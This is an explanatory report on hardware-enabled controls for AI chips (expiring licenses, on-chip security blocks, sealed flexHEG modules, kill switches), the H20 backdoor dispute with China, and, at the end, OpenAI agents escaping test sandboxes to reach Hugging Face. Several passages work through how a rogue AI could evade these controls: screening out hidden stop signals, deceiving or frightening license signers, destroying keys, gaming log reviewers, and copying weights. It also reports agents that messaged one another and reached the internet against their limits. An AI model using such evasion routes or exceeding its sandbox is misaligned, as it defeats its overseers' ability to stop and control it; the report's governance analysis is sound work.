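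A third kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer store the same 10,000 random bits, and each nonce specifies 50 of them that the license must supply. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. A forger would then know about half of any 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25, which could take 34 million tries, or about a year at one try a second.

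That estimate is too optimistic if the forger can get a new nonce after each wrong guess. Some nonces require mostly bits that earlier licenses have already revealed, and waiting for one of these cuts the expected time to forge a license to about three weeks. Storing 20,000 bits instead of 10,000 would raise the expected time to about 500 years.

### The attackers Petrie has in mind

The design is meant to stop people from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise. He also considers a harder case, a state that has the chips and does not mind being caught. The blocks must also not give anyone a way to stop legitimate chips or leak their data.

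An attacker might look for a way to run programs without going through the blocks, so Petrie would have auditors confirm that every path in the chip includes several of them. An attacker might also disturb the chip with a laser or a sudden change in voltage so that a check misfires. To defend against this, Petrie would randomize when the blocks run their checks and add detectors that reset the allowance.

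An attacker could also edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and rewires silicon. The parts of a modern AI chip are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and Petrie proposes placing the security circuits right beside the essential logic so that a slip would ruin both. If each edit took one minute, editing 10,000 blocks on a chip would take a week. One machine would take about 190 years to unlock 10,000 chips, but 12 weeks to unlock a dozen if none broke. A rogue AI would need a laboratory and people willing to work in it even to unlock a dozen.

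Ansari also thinks editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a state. He worries more about tampering during design or manufacturing, which could put the same back door into every chip. Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. If 1 percent of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, although the examiners would still have to recognize the change. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available protections for chip manufacturing and found that none was sufficient by itself.

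### What anyone has built

No chipmaker has announced a chip with Petrie's blocks. According to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Petrie now works on compute security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, where his projects include building off-switches for AI chips.

If chipmakers started now and the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip meters also held for off-switches, enough of the new chips would be in use by some point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Manufacturers would also have to agree to include the blocks, or buyers who disliked them could choose another brand. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that CNAS thinks countries would need to coordinate to get such mechanisms into all cutting-edge AI chips.

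A student thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), has come closer to a working circuit. Forzani wrote and tested a kill switch in circuit-description code for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. A trusted outside monitor sends a 64-byte trigger, the switch checks it with a secret key stored on the chip, and the chip then slows down or stops. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be less than a microsecond at the H100's speed.

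Forzani's switch stops the chip only when it receives a stop signal, so a holder who blocks the signal can keep the chip running. Forzani tries to prevent this by hiding the signal in ordinary-looking sentences, which an AI model would decode as it processed them. But Forzani found that software could detect these sentences by measuring how predictable the text is. An AI that screened its input could probably do the same.

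In September 2026 Nvidia announced a different kind of safeguard, a platform that combines software limits on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) with a watchdog called Sentry. Nvidia said it did this because agents had broken out of test environments in several recent cases (Nvidia, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*). Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) explains that this processor sits on the agent's only path to the model, so it can cut the agent off within milliseconds even if the agent has taken over the server's main software.

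Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes Sentry as a safety net, which is more accurate than the press's term, "kill switch". Sentry enforces the rules of whoever runs the servers, and no outside authorizer has to give permission. It could help a developer contain an AI on the developer's own machines, but not a copy running on servers without Sentry.

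Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in a conference talk that safety work assumes someone can always pull the plug, and that kill switches have to be part of the hardware, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. Ho leads the program behind Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI could therefore try the idea without waiting for Nvidia.

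### The key outside the chip

Petrie's design has no single point of failure on the chip, but a thief with the authorizer's key could license every block. This risk is part of Nvidia's case against kill switches, which it calls "single points of failure". Nvidia compares them to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that depended on officials having access to the keys.

If someone stole the authorizer's key, it would stay valid even after the theft was discovered, unlike the certificates stolen from Nvidia in 2022. Petrie's design puts the public key in the chip's wiring so that nobody can change it, which means no update could replace it. The thief could keep issuing licenses for as long as the chips lasted.

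Destroying every copy of the key would stop only the chips that have the blocks. A rogue AI running on older chips without them could therefore gain from destroying the key, because its opponents' newest chips would stop working while its own kept running.

### How the safeguards would hold against an intruder

Petrie would require several parties to sign, keep backups in separate places, and use different keys for different batches of chips. He would store the keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that sign messages without releasing the key.

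His paper considers human and state attackers but not AI systems, which are already good at breaking into networks. The Future of Life Institute cites an evaluation in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that has since been surpassed, completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network that evaluators thought would take people 20 hours.

A hardware security module would limit the damage from such a break-in. An intruder who controlled the computer connected to the module could not copy the key, but might be able to make the module sign false licenses. The false signing would end once somebody noticed and disconnected the computer, whereas a copied key would keep working.

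Petrie does not specify how many parties should sign. With five, the choice of rule affects both theft and destruction.

| Rule | Parties an attacker must control to issue licenses | Parties an attacker must disable to stop all licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can sign | 1 | 5 |
| All five must sign | 5 | 1 |
| Any three of five must sign | 3 | 3 |

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one party. If the five parties are independent, the chance of breaking into at least three is about 0.9 percent. If all five use the same software, a single flaw could let the attacker into all of them, and the chance rises back to about 10 percent. An AI that can attack many targets at once would benefit most from such a shared flaw, so the parties should use different software and different staff.

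The number of licenses is also a problem. Petrie assumes 36 trillion licenses over five years for a million chips, or about 230,000 a second, when calculating how often nonces might repeat. People cannot review that many individually, so they would have to approve a list of chips or customers and let computers do the signing. An intruder might then not need the key, because adding a dozen chips to a list of a million would be enough and much harder to notice. Each party could guard against this by keeping its own list and signing only for chips on it. If four of the parties signed whatever the first one forwarded, the attacker would need to break into only one.

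Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage from a theft. If a million chips were split into 100 batches, a stolen key would unlock only 10,000 of them. That would hinder a smuggler who wanted them all, but 10,000 chips could still be far more than a rogue AI needs to keep running. Separate keys also create more secrets to guard. If five parties share control of each batch, they have 500 secrets between them, and a party that keeps its 100 on one system could lose them all in one break-in.

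Backups protect against destruction but give a thief more places to steal from. Offline copies in vaults are the safest against an AI, which would need a person to open the vault.

Ansari rates shared cryptographic control as "speculative", his lowest category. He looked at proposals for approving training runs, but some of his questions also apply to chip licenses, including what should happen if one of the parties does not answer. If the system waits for an answer, an attacker can stop the chips by knocking enough parties offline. If it counts silence as approval, the attacker can get licenses issued the same way.

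### Deceiving the signers

An AI could also try to deceive the authorizers, the people who approve licenses. Petrie does not specify how authorizers should decide, so the design has no defense against this.

In the simplest deception, a front company with convincing paperwork could apply for licenses for a few chips, and the authorizer would issue them under its normal rules. Requiring several signatures would not help much if every signer relied on the same forged documents, but it would help more if each made its own inquiries, for instance by visiting the site.

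An emergency would put more pressure on the signers. An AI that caused an outage could pose as a hospital and ask for licenses through the backup channels that Petrie recommends, such as satellite links, while the signers were expecting urgent requests. It could also try to frighten them into stopping chips. If all five parties had to sign, convincing one of them that the key had been stolen would be enough to halt every chip that depended on that key.

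The signers could protect themselves by confirming unusual requests in person or by calling a number they already had. This takes time, and if licenses lasted only a day, honest customers' chips would begin shutting down while the signers were still working out which requests were real.

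## Sealed modules that enforce rules on a chip's use

Licenses and off-switches limit how long a chip runs, whatever it is computing. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would also limit what the chip computes. A second processor beside the AI chip would check its work against rules that can change over time. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if anybody breaks in.

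The idea came from David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by "davidad". According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo addressed to funders and engineers, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the overview. Its lead author, James Petrie, also designed the firmware license and the security blocks, and Dalrymple is a co-author.

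The memo called for a module that nobody could bypass, even with very sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. Because such a module would enforce the rules by itself, governments would not need a chip register, location checks or inspectors. Petrie and colleagues consider that version infeasible for now. They doubt that a device could automatically check everything governments care about, and they think nobody could justify relying so heavily on hardware that is not yet widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, and therefore a record of who owns each device and where it is.

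### Inside the enclosure

The second processor is called the guarantee processor. In the strongest design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a component in this position an interlock. A holder could feed false readings to a monitor attached to the side of a chip, but an interlock handles the same data that the chip uses. It can also stop the chip by blocking that data.

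The interlock would encrypt all data leaving the enclosure so that only chosen recipients could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power.

The enclosure's walls might contain a mesh of fine conductors. Drilling through a wall would change the mesh's electrical resistance, which a sensor would detect. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unplugged. If they detected a break-in, the module would erase its secret keys, including any key that the chip needs to start. O'Gara and colleagues also describe this option.

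More drastic responses would destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest discharging capacitors into it or igniting nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn through its circuits. The memo proposes a version that destroys the chip whenever the power runs out, so that an attacker can't just wait for the battery to die. But every chip would then need power throughout shipping to the customer.

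Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors that protect the rules separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger a chip's self-destruction remotely.

Banks and other businesses have long used smaller sealed devices to guard secret keys. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, IBM's 4758, which went on sale in 1998, had the highest US government rating for such devices, but researchers later extracted a key from one. Petrie and Aarne count four devices that now hold the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public break of any of them.

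AI chips are hard to seal because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a Blackwell chip. The enclosure needs openings for air or cooling liquid and for fast connections to other chips, and each opening is a possible way in for an attacker. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found little evidence on how well tamper-proofing works in practice. Petrie and Aarne cannot estimate what it would cost per device to defeat the best current enclosures, but they think states could probably do it.

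### A cap on training, step by step

To enforce a rule that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the modules would have to track which chips contributed to which results, as well as count the operations on their own chips. A training run spread over 10,000 chips could reach the cap with only about 10²² operations on each.

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this:

1. **Reset.** Each chip is off long enough to clear its memory. When it starts again, its module picks a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
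2. **Count.** The module tracks the chip's operations, for example from the chip's own counters, the programs it runs or its power use.
3. **Send.** When the chip sends data to another chip, its module attaches a log of every session that could have influenced the data, with the count for each.
4. **Merge.** The receiving module adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list a session, it keeps the higher count.
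5. **Enforce.** The module adds up the counts in its log and blocks any operation that would take the total over the cap.

The log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the modules kept only a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With the log, A's module lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes chips normally exchange.

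A holder might alter the chip so that it misreports its work. The guarantee processor could guard against this by redoing a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to recheck roughly one operation in 192. If the chip falsified 1,000 operations, the sample would have about a half-percent chance of missing all of them.

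It is harder to stop a developer from splitting one training run into several. The developer could train a model to just under the cap, save it, reset the chips and load the partly trained model as if it were ordinary data. The modules would therefore have to restrict the loading of any large file from outside, for example by requiring an auditor to vouch for it or making the developer wait. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

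Small amounts of data would have to get through without an explanation, or nobody could ask a model a question. A developer could exploit this by training several smaller models that each answer a different kind of question and work together as one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and they suggest setting the limits lower to account for this.

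### Who writes the rules

Modules would receive new rules as signed updates, much as chips receive firmware. The guarantee processor would install an update only if enough authorized parties had signed it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose requiring every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign any new rules. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and the module would lock its chip once its rules expired. Without this deadline, a holder could ignore a stricter update forever.

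Because of the deadline, a single state could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless it got its way. This would be safest for a state that had secretly found a way around the modules on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current rules. With three signers, one state could no longer stop the chips alone, but two could still do so together and make demands of the third.

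Letting any one state extend the rules would solve that problem, but a state could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state keep its key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

The states could also decide by majority vote. If any three of five signers could change the rules, whoever controlled three could pass a rule slowing the chips a rival depended on. An update can also change the list of signers, so the three could remove the other two and make their control permanent. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for larger changes, which would make a takeover harder but would not reverse one that had succeeded.

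Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. A veto protects against abuse, but it also means a new rule has to satisfy the state least worried about the danger. A rogue AI with influence over one signer could block any rule aimed at it.

Another safeguard against abuse is a permanent minimum of permitted computing, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired could still run approved programs or work in a small cluster. But if someone found a flaw in the minimum, the signers could not force owners to install a fix. Rules that limit future rules would be even harder to implement, because engineers would have to define something like "back door" precisely enough for a processor to check.

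States would also need a reason to stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple game between two powers. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state that breaks the agreement first can expect

1.5 × 0.9 × p,

where p is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The result is less than 1, and cheating does not pay, as long as p is below about 74 percent. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would drop to about 56 percent. The model treats conquest by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or the loss of control to AI, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic.

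Modules that enforce rules could make cheating more tempting. A state that had secretly learned to disable its own modules would have a better chance of winning a race against rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement in which modules only report violations would probably be more stable. Such modules might be the better choice for a treaty, but they would not stop a rogue AI from running.

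### Fitting modules to chips already sold

A manufacturer could put the module outside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne favor putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the data center. Owners can often replace this card, and some network cards can already encrypt traffic and read the AI chip's memory.

A network card is well placed to monitor a large training run, because chips in different servers constantly exchange results. It is less useful when a model fits in one server. The eight H100s in a typical server communicate over their own fast links, so little besides questions and answers would pass through the card. The card could still read the chips' memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated holder of the chips might falsify the data it receives.

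The holder might also swap the card for an ordinary one. O'Gara and colleagues describe components that compare identifiers and do not work in new combinations. Adding this check to chips already sold would presumably take a firmware update, which the holder would have to install.

Maintenance is another obstacle, because technicians cannot repair a chip in a box that must never open. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. The run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day, and hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Manufacturers could put spare chips in each enclosure. They could also make the enclosure bigger, up to a whole data center with cameras and seals on the doors. A larger enclosure would be quicker to set up, but a single break-in would expose many chips.

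*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering without destroying the chip would take one to three years. They think a complete retrofitted system could be in use within two to four years if it works easily with current hardware. They estimate it would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop.

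Building modules into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start.

Progress toward a working module has been modest. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip from outside by measuring its power use in fine detail, which is far from a sealed interlock. Two months later, Al Ramiah and colleagues still described flexHEGs as "conceptual". *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by the Washington think tank IFP, recommends a publicly funded research program like those of DARPA, the US defense research agency.

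Companies might pay for part of the work themselves, because a sealed enclosure would also protect model weights from thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry and government experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among security priorities. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want tamper protection for AI chips by 2028 or 2029 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard meant to protect AI companies from the most capable states. They note that new hardware security features take years to develop.

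### Could a module recognize a rogue AI?

Suppose every AI chip had a working module, and a rogue AI that only wanted to keep running got control of a dozen chips. A rule banning rogue AIs would not stop it, because the module cannot tell what an AI intends. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model searching a computer system for security flaws. The calculations are the same whether somebody plans to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the module has no reliable information about how the results are used.

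Petrie and Aarne suggest that the module could instead run a language model that reviews logs of the chip's programs and activity for indirect signs of disguised forbidden work. But a holder who does not mind being caught can keep changing the work until it passes review. States would want to inspect the reviewing software before trusting it, and a rogue AI that obtained a copy could test its disguises in private. A company might worry that a better reviewer would later find violations in its old logs, but an AI that had copied itself elsewhere by then would have less to fear.

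Rules about the quantity of computation are much easier to check, but the AI in this example would not break them. A dozen H100s running at their rated speed on 16-bit numbers would take more than 260 years to reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations, even if every operation counted toward it. The permanent minimum that protects ordinary users allows any computation on a small enough cluster, so it would protect the AI too. Petrie and colleagues argue that restricting small-scale computing is almost always futile, because determined people can get a few unrestricted chips.

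Limits on connections between chips have the same gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. These groups could not efficiently take part in a large training run, but they could still generate text efficiently, which is all that many customers and this AI need. A quantity rule would matter more if the AI tried to train a more capable successor.

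A rule could also require chip holders to set aside some computing power for supervising every running model, as Aarne and Petrie propose. The module could check that the holder had used the required amount. Unless the rule also specified the supervising program, a rogue AI could satisfy it with a supervisor that approved everything.

Rules about a model's origin are more promising. A module can compute the fingerprint of a model's weights when they load and compare it with a list. A list of banned models would be easy to evade, because changing a single weight gives the model a new fingerprint. A new ban might also take up to three months to reach a chip whose holder refused the update. A list of approved models would be much stronger, because any altered model would fail the check. But an unaltered copy of an approved model would pass even if the model had begun acting against its developer,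 so the rule would also need to require approved safeguards around it.

A list of approved models would burden people who train or modify their own. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips limited to approved models could run without a license, and that owners who wanted to do anything else would apply for one. University researchers would notice this restriction immediately, though most commercial users might never do so.

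The modules could also keep a model from running on chips without approved modules. A model trained on chips with modules would exist outside them only in encrypted form, and only approved modules would have the keys to decrypt it. If the AI copied its weights to a hijacked server, the copy would be useless. This protection would work even if nobody had recognized that the AI had gone rogue. However, it would have to be in place before anyone copied the weights in readable form, and the AI could still do harm over the internet from the chips it was already running on.

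Models whose weights were already in circulation could still run on chips without modules. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, with owners returning some to have modules fitted, but they expect small amounts of computing power to stay outside any system. The capable open model that runs on two H100s is already public, so no module could now restrict access to it.

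## The dispute over H20 chips and kill switches

A mechanism built into new chips can work only if customers buy those chips. In 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of selling a chip, the H20, that Americans could track and shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied this, but the suspicion gave Chinese officials a reason to steer buyers toward other chips.

### The summons

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within US export limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The Trump administration blocked its sale, then lifted the block in mid-July 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (Associated Press, via CTV News). A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal security.

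The regulator based its suspicion on statements by Americans. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The claim about lawmakers was true, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress.

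It is unclear whether the regulator was alleging that both technologies were built into the H20 or only that they were mature. Caixin reported that the regulator made the stronger claim. Nvidia responded to that claim, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

Tracking was technically plausible because the H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, on which engineers have run the timing check. But that check needs the owner's cooperation, so it would be hard to run secretly.

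Remote shutdown was harder to believe. Readers raised the main objections in comments on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. An AI chip does not handle its server's network traffic, so the owner could block a stop command. If the chip needed regular permission to run, the owner would soon notice. A stop signal hidden in ordinary text, like Forzani's, is still possible in principle. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in one of the comments, was skeptical that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor because the regulator's announcement gave little detail.

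Chinese experts interviewed for CTILS's *Experts* (2025) warned that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide. That risk is also a reason to doubt that Nvidia would have installed one.

### Hidden trackers

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. They hid the trackers in packaging and sometimes inside Dell and Super Micro servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Reuters' two sources said the authorities did this only to selected shipments under investigation (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Fortune (2025) adds that American law enforcement had used such trackers for decades, though only recently for chips, and that the aim was to build cases against smugglers.

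These trackers were separate devices, and the reports did not suggest that they could affect a chip. They help investigators during transport, when a timing check does not work, but smugglers who find one can throw it away.

The reports were still alarming for Chinese buyers because some American servers had contained hidden American tracking devices, and a buyer could not tell which ones without opening them. Chinese authorities were also steering companies away from the H20 that August, according to the Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*. The suspicion extended beyond Nvidia. The day after Reuters' report, the South China Morning Post reported that the Xiluodu dam had stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns.

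### Nvidia's argument

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia denies that its chips have a kill switch and argues that no chip should have one. Its chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centers, and Nvidia calls a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It says good security uses several layers of protection so that no one flaw can shut down a system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

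Nvidia says that when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, governments and companies hurried to remove the danger. Nvidia also says the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

As a historical example, Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip whose keys officials could obtain. Nvidia writes that researchers found flaws that could allow tampering, and that users lost confidence in the system simply because the government had a backdoor.

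Some supporters of kill switches point out that people can already locate or wipe a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replies that the phone's owner chooses and controls those features. It compares a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't drive. Nvidia accepts software for monitoring and diagnosing chips if customers know about it and consent.

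That consent has since become less voluntary. Nvidia is now requiring foreign neoclouds to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been mostly optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check chips on site, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A cloud company that has to run the software does not control it the way people control tracking on their phones.

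### Replies to Nvidia

Supporters of location checks reply that they cannot disable anything, which largely answers the worry about a single point of failure. Someone who broke into the landmark servers could learn where chips were or falsify the results, but could not turn off a CT scanner.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports the views of the institute's working group on chip exports. Members valued even a rough location because it would help officials decide which chips to investigate. They were more cautious about monitoring what chips compute, which would require much more detailed data about customers. Even a harmless location check would not have satisfied the Chinese regulator, which had complained about tracking as well as shutdown.

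Expiring licenses and off-switches do let someone stop a chip, so their supporters cannot defend them by denying this. One argument they can make is that the proposals are public. The owner of a chip with Petrie's security blocks could know that the blocks were there, who held the signing key and how much of the license was left. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it does little to answer the parking-brake objection, because buyers who know that someone else can stop a chip may choose a different one. The Clipper Chip was also public, and by Nvidia's account people distrusted it because they knew that officials had a way in.

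Several parties could also share control, as Petrie suggests. Whether this would reassure a foreign buyer depends on whose approval each usage license requires. If the American and Chinese governments each held a key for the same chips and both had to sign every license, either government could still stop the other country's companies from using their chips by refusing to sign.

If either government's signature were enough to keep a chip running, neither could cut off the other's companies, and a chip would stop only when both refused to sign. That rule would be useless for export control, because China could license smuggled chips. It could still work against a rogue AI that both governments wanted to stop, although anyone who stole either key could keep the AI's chips running. China might therefore accept a shared switch for emergencies even if it would never accept one for export control.

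### From the H20 to the H200

The US government later allowed China to buy a better chip, the H200. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US customers. Sellers had to identify the chips' eventual users, and the chips had to pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Tang and Tran list no condition that required a hardware-enabled mechanism. They cite researchers who estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s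 on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026.

Beijing then limited imports itself. Tang and Tran write that officials reportedly required some importers to buy Chinese chips too, in a "70:30" ratio, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless they strictly needed them. Washington had approved sales to 10 companies by May, but the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

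About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than four times CNAS's central estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending October 25. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had stepped down the week before. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. In April he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after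 Huang's exit* (2026).

### What turned China away from Nvidia

*Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to nearly zero before the H200 deliveries began. The backdoor dispute may have contributed, since officials raised the alarm about the H20 and then told companies to avoid it, but there were at least two other causes.

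Some Chinese companies may have passed over the H20 because it was weak. Under US export limits, it was about the best AI chip they could legally buy from Nvidia until the H200 decision. The H20's weakness cannot explain why 600,000 better chips sat in Hong Kong after Washington had approved their sale.

China's industrial policy explains that more easily. Tang and Tran describe a long effort to rely less on American technology, with imports filling gaps while Chinese chipmakers expand. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for running finished models.

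Fear of a shutdown could have led to the same policy. Disabling chips during training would delay a new model, but disabling the chips that run finished models would stop services people use every day. Officials who worried about a hidden switch could therefore have supported the same rules as officials who only wanted to help Huawei.

The companies' behavior suggests they were less worried than the regulator. By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers got chips through intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Scarcity accounts for much of the price increase, but companies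 that seriously expected the Americans to switch off their chips would hardly have spent so much on them.

James writes that Chinese chips already dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. The best known are Huawei's Ascend chips, though Tang and Tran judge Nvidia's H200 better in software, in linking many chips together and in performance per watt. Nvidia says that none of its chips has a kill switch, so Chinese buyers who chose Huawei were not avoiding a known one, and the H20 case is weak evidence of how customers would react to a real switch. It is better evidence of how a government might react, since the Chinese regulator acted on proposals in Washington and a technology that it said was mature. If an American law put a real switch in every exported chip, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to keep those chips out.

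Buyers elsewhere have less choice for now. If Tang and Tran's figures are right, Chinese factories will make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026, and Chinese companies want those for themselves. A cloud company in Malaysia that disliked Nvidia's location checks would struggle to replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's. Tang and Tran warn that the resulting influence over buyers may not last, because each new layer of monitoring gives them another reason to develop or buy alternatives.

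If buyers do switch, chips without mechanisms will be most common in the places least willing to let outsiders stop their chips. This would matter most for an agreement to limit large training runs, because a country with enough of its own chips could train a frontier model without anyone's license. It would matter less for a rogue AI that could already use older Nvidia chips.

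## The AI Kill Switch Act and the agents that broke into Hugging Face

A company that runs an AI model on its own or rented machines can stop it with software, without changing any chip or persuading a foreign buyer to accept a kill switch. OpenAI had to do this in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down.

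### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud, and left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and agents stuck on these caused most of the trouble. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

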